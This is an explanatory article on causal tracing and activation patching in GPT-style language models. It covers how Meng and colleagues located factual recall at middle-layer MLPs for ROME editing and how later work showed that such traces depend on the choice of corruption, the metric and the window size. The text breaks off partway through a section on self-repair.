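# Causal tracing of factual recall in language models, and whether it shows where to edit

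## What does it mean to locate a fact in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next. These models complete many factual sentences correctly. For example, OpenAI's GPT models tend to continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". This fact comes from the text the models were trained on, and it is stored in some form in the numbers that training adjusted.

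Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They corrupt the model's input, restore selected parts of its internal computation, and see which parts bring back the right answer. They used their findings to build ROME, a method for rewriting single facts inside a model. Researchers dispute whether a trace shows where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no relation between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it succeeds.

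Both groups write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt contains s and r, and the model has to predict o.

### One prompt through a transformer

These models are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le", so the prompt has seven tokens: The, Space, Need, le, is, in, downtown. The token "le" is the last subject token, the first position where the whole name is available to the model.

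Each token starts out as a vector that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At position i, layer l does this:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h is the hidden state, a is the output of the layer's attention and m is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer). Each layer adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Seven positions and 48 layers make 336 hidden states, any of which might carry information about Seattle.

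Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the state at "le" can draw on "The", "Space" and "Need" but not on "is in downtown". The MLP handles each position separately. After the last layer, the model decodes the hidden state at the final position, "downtown", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a slightly longer prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", Hase and colleagues measured a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle".

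Because attention is one-way, the hidden states at "le" are the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the city, the architect or the height. If the model retrieves anything at that position, it does so before the prompt has stated the relation. The answer comes from the state at "downtown", so information that arises at "le" can affect the answer only if attention carries it to "downtown".

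### The MLP as a key-value memory

MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters (8d² per layer against 4d² for attention, where d is the width of the hidden state), which makes them an obvious place to look for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out bias terms, an MLP computes

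FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where K and V are weight matrices and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, and the row of V with the same number is its value. The layer compares the input x with every key by a dot product, applies f to get a coefficient for each key, multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. The number of key-value pairs is typically four times the width of the hidden state, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). To illustrate the idea, Geva and colleagues describe a key that matches text about a period of time ending in "a", paired with a value that favours "while" as the next word.

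The algebra holds for any MLP, so it doesn't show whether a trained model's keys and values mean anything. Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training passages that gave each key its highest coefficient, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow (one key matched passages ending in "substitutes"). From layer 10 upwards, they were more often about topics, such as television shows.

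The values gave weaker results. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top token matched the one that followed the passage that most strongly activated the key. Agreement was close to zero up to layer 10 and then rose to 3.5%, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but leaves the great majority of values without a match. Layers also usually combine many key-value pairs. A typical input gave non-zero coefficients to between 10% and 50% of the pairs, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. The experiment therefore supports the picture of MLPs as pattern detectors whose outputs add up. It did not test whether a fact like the Space Needle's location has its own row, but that seems unlikely as a general rule because layers combine so many values.

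Meng and colleagues borrowed the terms "key" and "value" but used "key" for the whole vector of coefficients, which the second weight matrix maps to a value.

### Three questions in one

"Where is the fact?" can mean at least three things:

1. Which activations carry the fact while the model processes this prompt? An activation is a vector that the model computes for one particular input, such as the hidden state at "le" after layer 15. A different subject gives a different vector.
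2. Which weights produce it? Weights are the numbers that training fixes and that the model uses for every input, such as K and V.
3. Which weights should someone change in order to alter the model's answer?

Nothing in the architecture guarantees that the answers coincide. The hidden state after layer 15 is a sum of contributions from every layer up to that point, so finding the fact there doesn't show which layers added it. An edit also doesn't have to be made where the original information came from, because a change in some other layer might add a vector that outweighs it.

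Hase and colleagues insist on this separation. Much earlier work had checked a claim about location by editing the component and confirming that the model's behaviour changed. They point out that this check doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation signal is stronger, whether that component is necessary for the change, or whether editing another component would have worked as well or better.

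### Treatment, mediator, outcome

Causal tracing addresses the question about activations. Its logic comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a part that does not. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also cover non-linear systems. (The direct effect is older. Robins and Greenland defined it in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).)

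One of Pearl's examples is a drug that gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and aspirin has an effect of its own on the disease. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients take aspirin if and only if they take the drug, and that their chances of recovery are these:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
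|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30% | 40% |
| Drug | 50% | 75% |

The total effect is 75 − 30 = 45 percentage points, the difference between patients on the drug, who also take aspirin, and patients on neither. The direct effect is 50 − 30 = 20 points, the change when patients get the drug but their aspirin stays at the level it would have had without the drug, which is none. The indirect effect is 40 − 30 = 10 points, the change when patients don't get the drug but do get the aspirin they would have taken on it.

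The direct effect of 20 points and the indirect effect of 10 add up to 30, and the other 15 points of the total effect come from the drug and the aspirin acting together. Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects add up to the total in linear systems but not in general. In general, the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, taking the drug away from patients who keep taking the aspirin has a direct effect of −35 points, so the total effect is 10 − (−35) = 45.

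Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that, for this patient, works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect of the treatment is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. A small indirect effect is therefore poor evidence that a mediator is unnecessary.

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine, because researchers would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. With a neural network, researchers can make this comparison by running it on a sentence, changing something, and running it again with everything else exactly the same.

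Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used this to study gender bias in language models, mainly GPT-2. Their treatment is a change of wording, and their mediators are attention heads (which copy information between positions) and neurons (the single numbers in a hidden state). In their example, the model assigns "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To get a neuron's indirect effect, they keep the word "nurse", set that one neuron to the value it takes under "man", and let the rest of the computation run.

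Vig and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them, and intervening on about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of intervening on all the neurons. Two other results complicate this apparently sharp localisation. The location depended on the kind of component used as the mediator, since the heads with large effects were in the middle layers, while the neurons with large effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. The effects of intervening on the neurons one at a time also added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all the neurons at once, which is the same kind of interaction as between the drug and aspirin, but much larger.

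The common alternative was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Suppose a probe predicts "Seattle" from the hidden state at "le" with high accuracy. The information might be there by coincidence, without the model using it to produce the answer, or the probe might have learned the association between the name and the city from its own training examples. In either case, its accuracy shows only a correlation. An intervention changes the activation itself. If the probability of "Seattle" then changes, the activation helps cause the prediction, at least for the replacement value the researcher chose.

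Meng and colleagues applied the scheme to facts, with damage to the subject's name as the treatment, a hidden state as the mediator and the probability of the correct object as the outcome. The mediator is still an activation, so they needed a different kind of experiment to draw conclusions about weights.

### Editing a fact and testing the edit

Knowledge editing means changing a trained model's weights so that it states a different answer for one chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. An edit might move the Space Needle to Paris. Researchers put three tests to it, and Meng and colleagues score them as follows:

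- Efficacy: on the prompt used for the edit, does the new object now get a higher probability than the old one?
- Generalisation: does the same hold for paraphrases of that prompt?
- Specificity: for other subjects that share the old object, such as other Seattle landmarks, does the old object still get the higher probability?

Each score is the percentage of cases that pass, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down. Hase and colleagues use graded versions that run from 0 to 1. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability divided by the largest rise possible. For example, if an edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Their paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. Their neighbourhood score is 1 when the new object's probability does not change for a similar subject,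 and 0 when it changes as much as possible.

How specific an edit appears depends on how hard the test is. An older benchmark, zsRE, tests specificity with a randomly drawn question unrelated to the edit. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL by plain fine-tuning (further training on the new statement, here in one layer), accuracy on those questions fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They then built CounterFact, a dataset that tests an edit on close neighbours of its subject. Under plain fine-tuning, success on those neighbours fell from 78.1% to 40.4%, while efficacy was 100%.

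CounterFact contains 21,919 records on 20,391 subjects. Meng and colleagues derived them from ParaRel, a collection of facts with hand-written paraphrase templates, and found the neighbours by querying the public database WikiData. Every record asks for a false answer, so that success cannot simply reflect something the model already favoured. Record 1067 moves a Turkish university to Scotland:

| Part of the record | Content |
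|---|---|
| Prompt for the edit | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| True object | Ankara |
| New object | Glasgow |
| Paraphrase prompts (2) | "The headquarter of Gazi University is located in"; "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Neighbourhood prompts (10) | The same relation for TRT Haber, TRT Avaz, AnadoluJet, Agricultural Bank (twice), National Intelligence Organization, MKE Ankaragücü, Turkish Red Crescent, Turkish Historical Society and Gençlerbirliği S.K. |
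| Generation prompts (10, in three wordings) | Unfinished sentences about what lies around the headquarters, which restaurants are nearby and how to get there, for example "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating" |

The generation prompts ask for free text and never state the relation directly. A model that had only learned to output "Glasgow" after one particular phrasing would probably still describe Ankara.

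The scores need a baseline because the unedited model gets some records wrong. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL assigns a higher probability to the false object than to the true one in 22.2% of the records, and it assigns the higher probability to the true object for only 78.1% of the neighbourhood prompts. An editor that left every neighbour unchanged would therefore score about 78% on specificity.

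## How does causal tracing work, and what did it find?

To trace a fact, a researcher runs the model on the same prompt in three ways. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the subject's name. In the corrupted run with restoration, the name is still damaged, but the researcher puts back one piece of the computation from the clean run.

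### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual. The researcher stores every hidden state and records the probability of "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which are the vectors that enter the first layer. For every subject token i,

h\*(i, 0) = h(i, 0) + ε

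where the star marks the corrupted run and ε is a vector of random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero. Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to three times the standard deviation of token embeddings, which they measured over a body of text. The words "is in downtown" go in undamaged. The model therefore still receives the relation, but it has mostly lost the information about which building the sentence describes, and the probability of "Seattle" usually drops.

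The corrupted run with restoration starts with the same corruption. At a chosen token i and layer l, the researcher replaces the corrupted hidden state with the one from the clean run, then lets the model finish without further changes. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored state carries information that the rest of the model can use to produce the answer. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of results, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap.

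Some results in the grid are predictable, and so less informative than the rest. Restoring the final layer's state at the last token fully recovers the clean probability, because the model computes its output from that vector alone. Restoring the embedding of "downtown" has no effect, because it received no noise.

### Total and indirect effects

Write P(o) for the probability of the correct object in the clean run and P\*(o) for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect of the damage is

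TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

The indirect effect of one hidden state is the part of the probability that comes back when the researcher restores it:

IE(i, l) = P\*(o, with h(i, l) restored) − P\*(o)

This has the same form as the indirect effect in Pearl's drug example, where patients got the aspirin without the drug. Here the model gets a corrupted name, but one of its hidden states is set to the value it would have had with the name intact. The corrupted run therefore corresponds to the untreated condition, and repairing the name corresponds to the treatment.

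In the Space Needle trace by Hase and colleagues, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one hidden state at "le" raised the probability to 0.462 (an invented figure), the indirect effect of that state would be 0.462 − 0.001 = 0.461, half of what the noise removed. The indirect effect would be zero if restoring a state left the probability at 0.001, and negative if it pushed the probability lower.

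Averaging over many facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each cell of the grid, the average indirect effect (AIE). Prompts differ in length, so Meng and colleagues grouped positions by role, such as the last subject token or the last prompt token, before averaging.

The averages are in percentage points of probability, so they give more weight to facts the model predicted with high probability. If a probability drops from 0.10 to 0.02 and restoring a state brings back half of the drop, the indirect effect is 0.04. That is less than a tenth of the 0.461 in the Space Needle example, although the state repairs the same share of the damage.

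### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly. To find them, they used the model to continue prompts from CounterFact, always choosing the most probable next token, and kept the texts in which the model produced the correct object before any other capitalised word. They cut each text off just before the object and used the remainder as the prompt. They repeated every trace with ten different draws of noise.

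On these prompts, the correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. The average in the corrupted run likely stays above zero because the undamaged words narrow down the possible answers. In one trace, the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" to guess that a musician played the piano.

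Hidden states had large effects in two regions. Meng and colleagues expected the first, in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, because the answer has to reach the position where the model makes its prediction. They did not expect the second, in earlier layers at the last subject token. The effect there peaked at layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0), where restoring one vector brought back 8.7 percentage points on average, a little under half of the total effect.

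A hidden state mixes the outputs of many layers, so Meng and colleagues also restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately. Restoring the output of a single module had almost no effect. They inferred that the decisive information builds up over several layers, and restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, from four below a chosen layer to five above it. At the last subject token, the average effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

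In an appendix, Meng and colleagues give the average probabilities after such restorations. The last column of the table shows each average minus the corrupted baseline of 8.47%.

| What they restored | Average probability | Rise over the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Ten MLP outputs around layer 17, last subject token | 15.0% | 6.5 points |
| Ten attention outputs around layer 32, last token of the prompt | 16.5% | 8.0 points |
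| The best single hidden state for each fact, last subject token | 19.5% | 11.0 points |
| The best run of ten attention outputs for each fact, any position | 19.4% | 10.9 points |
| The best run of ten MLP outputs for each fact, any position | 23.6% | 15.1 points |

In the appendix, Meng and colleagues write that restoring the peak hidden state, around layer 15, also raises the probability to 15.0%, which would be an effect of 6.5 points instead of the 8.7 in the main text. The 15.0% may be a mistake, since it agrees with the 6.6 points for MLP outputs.

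The lower rows show that the averages hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best run of MLP outputs separately for each fact, they recovered about 80% of the total effect, compared with about 35% for the run around layer 17 at the last subject token. Some of this difference comes from the selection, because picking a maximum always gives a higher figure than fixing the location in advance. The rest arises because different facts depend on different layers or tokens. The peak at layer 15 is for the average of 1,000 facts and may be far from the peak for any one of them.

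Some individual traces differ from the average in ways that make sense. In a sentence about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" mattered and "Electric" did not. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on "Madame", presumably because it suggests that she was French. Its correct answer may therefore be a guess based on her title rather than a recalled fact about her.

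### Freezing the MLPs

Suppose restoring the state at "le" after layer 5 brings "Seattle" back. The state might already contain the location, or it might contain only a clean version of the name, which later layers still have to convert into a location. The indirect effect could be the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, Meng and colleagues again restored a single hidden state at the last subject token, but froze the output of every MLP at that token to its value in the corrupted run. The restored state could still affect later layers through the residual stream and attention, but not through later MLPs at that token. This measures what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, the effect a cause has through a chosen set of paths. The difference between the ordinary trace and the trace with frozen MLPs is the part of the effect that depends on the MLPs at that token.

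In GPT-2 XL, freezing the MLPs removed most of the effect of states in the lowest layers but little of the effect of states in higher layers, with the transition in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that the low-layer states are inputs to the middle-layer MLPs, and that the higher states contain those MLPs' output.

The effect of restoring a low-layer state mostly disappears when the MLPs above it are frozen, even though the restored state is exactly the same. If the state were enough by itself, freezing the MLPs would make little difference, so they must normally process it in a way that the rest of the model depends on. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" therefore attributes the early site to a computation and not just to a vector.

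Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the experiment on a larger model, GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used 501 facts that GPT-J predicts correctly. When they froze the MLPs at the last subject token, the curve fell well below the ordinary one, and the gap shrank after layer 8. They took layers 3 to 8 as the critical range. As a control, they froze the attention modules at that token instead, which didn't shift the curve.

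Some of this pattern follows from the experiment's design. Freezing the MLPs only matters above the restored state, so it affects nearly all of them when that state is at layer 2 but only two when it is at layer 25. The gap therefore has to close towards the top of any model. But the design doesn't determine where the gap starts to close, and in GPT-J it starts when about two thirds of the MLPs are still above the restored state. This supports the claim that the lower and middle MLPs contribute most to factual recall at the last subject token.

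The attention control is less informative because the other tokens of the name stay corrupted in the restored run. Whether or not attention at "le" is frozen, it can use only damaged versions of "Space" and "Need". The control suggests that attention does little further processing of the restored state at that position, but it doesn't measure what attention contributes in a normal run, when it brings in the rest of the name.

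### Other models and other methods

Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which are smaller than GPT-2 XL, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. For GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, they reused the prompts from GPT-2 XL, dropped those where the larger model predicted a different word, and adjusted the noise to the size of the model's embeddings. Every model had an early site at the last subject token, with large effects for the MLPs, but the layer where the effects peaked varied.

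One difference was that attention had a more visible effect in the first layers at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in these models, or that the models may have to gather information from the name's tokens within one or two layers because they have fewer layers overall. The frozen-attention test on GPT-J led Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues to favour the second explanation, but that test has the weakness described above. Another difference was that, in GPT-NeoX, restoring a hidden state at an earlier subject token made the correct answer less likely, on average, than leaving the whole name damaged.

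The two sites also appear outside the GPT family. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports them in all four models it covers. It found a weaker early peak in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

Being the last token to receive noise does not fully explain why the early site falls at the last subject token. When Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller, which they attribute to the damage to the relation, but were still concentrated at the last subject token. The strength and type of noise do affect a trace.

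*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, an early version of their paper, opens with a demonstration that uses a second subject instead of noise. The model processes a sentence about the sport of the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, and the researchers overwrite one hidden state with the matching state from a sentence about the soccer player Megan Rapinoe. At some positions and layers, this replacement changes the prediction from basketball to soccer. The strong effects again fall at an early and a late site. The transplanted vector carries something specific to Rapinoe, so restoring a state does more than remove noise.

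Meng and colleagues compared their traces with integrated gradients, an older method for explaining predictions. A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a very small change in an activation. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a baseline value to the actual one, here in 50 steps. For the few example facts that Meng and colleagues plotted, the maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs. They concluded that integrated gradients are very sensitive to local features but miss the large-scale logic that traces reveal.

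That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Nobody knows independently where these facts are processed, so a disagreement between two methods can't show which is right. A clear pattern is easier to interpret than a scattered one, but that doesn't make it more accurate. The case for the traces depends on the interventions, which show that restoring a state changes the model's output.

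### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues propose a mechanism. Each MLP in the middle layers takes an input that encodes the subject and produces an output that adds remembered properties of that subject. The outputs accumulate over several layers. Attention in the higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the last token, where the model predicts the object. The hypothesis places a factual association:

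1. in the MLP modules,
2. at specific middle layers,
3. while the model processes the last token of the subject.

They also conjecture that the order and arrangement of the middle layers have no special role, so any one of the middle-layer MLPs could store any fact equally well.

On average across facts, the traces directly support the claim about the last subject token. Restoring a single state at that token recovers much of the answer's probability. This result appears in several models and holds when the next token is also corrupted. The claim isn't true of every name, and Mitsubishi Electric and Windows Media Player are exceptions.

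The claim about the module also has good support, from the gap between 6.6 and 1.6 points and from the experiment with frozen MLPs. Attention still matters at the early site, because the model couldn't recognise a name of several tokens without it. A necessary step can have a small indirect effect if it works only in combination with other steps, as Pearl's drug does with aspirin, or if the model spreads it over many layers.

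The traces support only a broad range of layers. Restoring a single MLP output had a negligible effect, the restored runs covered ten layers at a time, and the effect peaked at different layers for different facts. Anyone who picks one layer to edit, as Meng and colleagues do with ROME, is choosing the middle of a range averaged over many facts.

The traces test activations, not weights, so they don't by themselves show that the MLPs store the fact. That conclusion also assumes that the input to the MLPs contained the name but not yet the city. The frozen-MLP experiment makes this assumption plausible, because low-layer states had little effect without the MLPs. But it shows only that the later layers couldn't use those states directly. The states might already contain information about Seattle in a form that needs more processing.

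The traces also leave unclear what the MLPs add. Meng and colleagues describe the MLPs' output as remembered properties of the subject, such as a location. But the same traces would appear if the MLPs only identified the entity that the tokens "Space", "Need" and "le" name together, and some later component looked up the city. In both cases, restoring the state after the middle layers would help, and freezing the MLPs would remove the effect of the states before them. The Rapinoe demonstration is also consistent with both accounts, because a vector that meant only "Megan Rapinoe" could still lead to the answer "soccer". To decide between them, researchers have to examine what the state at the last subject token contains.

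Tracing gives the least support to the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact. Meng and colleagues based it on work by Zhao and colleagues on BERT, an earlier transformer. Meng and colleagues' project page describes that work as showing that swapping adjacent layers has only a minimal effect on the model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues object that rearranging a transformer's layers arbitrarily would greatly damage its performance, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. The two findings are compatible, because swapping neighbours is a much smaller change than an arbitrary reordering, but evidence about neighbours isn't enough to support a conjecture about the whole middle range. Tracing can't provide the missing evidence, because it measures which layers contribute to a fact in the model as trained, not what other layers could do with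 different weights. Meng and colleagues therefore tested the conjecture by changing the weights of a single MLP.

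## How far does a trace depend on the way it is made?

The traces behind the localised factual association hypothesis mostly follow one method. Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the subject's name, restored ten neighbouring MLP outputs at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer. Researchers who use activation patching (the general name for copying activations from one run of a model into another) often make different choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* to see how much the results changed.

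### Noise or another subject

A researcher can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Kinkakuji Temple" instead of adding noise to it. In the corrupted run, the model then processes an ordinary sentence whose correct answer is "Kyoto", and the researcher checks which activations from the clean run bring back "Paris". The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

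Zhang and Nanda put together 145 such pairs from prompts that Meng and colleagues had published, and used each prompt in both roles. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 49.0%, compared with 27.0% in the original sample. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, close to where Meng and colleagues had found it, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps, and the gap appeared whichever metric they used. Noise also gave the more pronounced peak in GPT-2 Large.

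One possible reason is that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data, which stops parts of the model from working normally. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When noise was added to the second "John", they attended almost equally to "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a name swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). This evidence comes from another task and a much smaller model, and Zhang and Nanda call it tentative.

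The two corruptions also remove different information, and a patch can only reveal components that process the difference between the two prompts it compares. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" shows which components handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation shows which ones handle the language. Noise removes nearly everything about the Eiffel Tower, including the fact that it is a landmark, which a swap with another landmark would preserve. Some of the peak under noise may therefore come from MLPs that work out what kind of thing the name refers to, rather than recalling this particular fact.

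Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. When Zhang and Nanda traced addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

Meng and colleagues had tested other kinds of noise. When they cut the standard deviation to a third of its usual value, the damage became too small for a useful trace. Noise that matched the mean and covariance of real token embeddings did enough damage, as did uniform noise between plus and minus three standard deviations of the embeddings, although the effects were smaller in both cases. The uniform noise has a standard deviation only about 1.7 times that of the embeddings, so it is also weaker than the usual noise. These tests show that the early site doesn't depend on one exact noise distribution,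 but they don't address the objection from swaps because they all use noise.

The demonstration with Shaquille O'Neal and Megan Rapinoe comes closest to answering this question. It used two real subjects and still found an early site, but it moved whole hidden states, while Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs. The two results are consistent if the state at the last subject token carries the decisive information and the middle-layer MLPs contribute less of it than the noise traces suggest.

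### Probability or logit difference

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. To convert them, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one chosen wrong answer.

The two metrics can rank the same components differently. Suppose that only three answers are possible, and that restoring components A, B and C in turn gives these invented logits:

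| | Seattle | Paris | London | Seattle minus Paris | Probability of Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| A restored | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 11.7% |
| B restored | 6 | 4 | 0 | +2 | 87.9% |
| C restored | 0 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 1.7% |

B adds three times as much to Seattle's logit as A does, but it looks more than eight times as important when measured by probability, which it raises by 86 points compared with 10 for A. C raises the logit difference by 3, compared with 2 for A, but doesn't make Seattle any more likely because it only replaces one wrong answer with another.

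Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because the components of a transformer add vectors to the residual stream, and these additions translate fairly directly into additions to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn about cases like C. A corrupted run usually gives a wrong answer a high score, so a patch that only damages the model can lower that score and look like a partial repair. They advise computing several metrics and checking the individual logits.

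Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 small contains two attention heads that make the right name less likely in the John and Mary task. After a name swap, the probability of the right name averaged 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points on average. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads when they measured probability, but found both when they used the logit difference.

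For factual recall, the metric affects how strongly a trace points to the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position in GPT-2 XL, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect when measured by logit difference.

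This affects the claim about the last subject token, which is otherwise the best-supported part of the hypothesis. The sums are a rough measure of where recall takes place, because they include the first few layers, where restoring an MLP has a large effect in GPT-2 whatever the task. Still, the claim that the last subject token dominates holds much better for probability than for logit difference. Corrupting the prompt by swapping subjects flattens the peak across layers but makes the last subject token stand out more from the rest of the name.

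### One layer or several

With the ten-layer window that Meng and colleagues used, a peak "at layer 17" refers to layers 13 to 22 together.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring the MLP outputs of neighbouring layers together with restoring each one separately and adding up the effects. If the layers contributed independently and the metric were linear, the two results would be equal. With the original settings, which used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

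Part of this difference can come from the metric. In the table above, restoring A raises the probability of "Seattle" by 10 points. If two components like A, each worth 2 logits, were restored separately, their gains would add up to 20 points. Restoring them together would raise Seattle's logit to 4, equal to Paris's, and its probability by 48 points, even though the layers don't cooperate in this example. But the metric can't be the full explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found a joint peak at least 20% higher across their combinations of settings, some of which used the logit difference.

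They suggest two other causes. The first is that when only layer 14 is restored, layer 15 still receives a mostly corrupted state and adds corrupted output, which restoring both layers prevents. The second is that one step of the computation may require several layers working together. In either case, the peak reflects the effect of the whole group and gives no reason to think that its middle layer is special.

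### Sufficient or necessary

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run. Researchers can also put corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the first method tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the second tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Take two components, A and B, that feed into the answer. In an AND arrangement, the model needs both of them. In an OR arrangement, either one is enough. Testing A alone gives these results, and B would give the same:

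| Test | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in a corrupted run | The answer stays wrong, because B is still corrupted | The right answer returns |
| Corrupt A in a clean run | The right answer disappears | The answer stays right, because B still works |

A researcher who only restores activations would miss both components in the AND case, and one who only corrupts them would miss both in the OR case.

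AND arrangements are likely in names that span several tokens. In a simplified example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the head's output in a corrupted run does not recover "Prize", because a random word is still in the place of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does recover it. In a clean run, corrupting either the head or the neuron is enough to lose the answer.

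This may partly explain why attention had such a small average effect at the last subject token. Restoring the attention output that brings "Space" to the position of "le" still leaves the model with a noisy "Need" and "le".

Restoring the neuron in the example works because its clean output already reflects everything the head did before it. Restoring a middle-layer activation likewise brings in the results of all the clean computation that led up to it, so a strong effect at layer 15 does not rule out essential steps at layer 5. Whether a restored state is sufficient also depends on what the corruption left intact. The restored state at "le" is enough to produce "Seattle" only if "is in downtown" has not been corrupted.

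### When other layers compensate

Corrupting a component in a clean run may not show whether the model depends on it, because later parts of the model may change what they do in response. Researchers call this self-repair.

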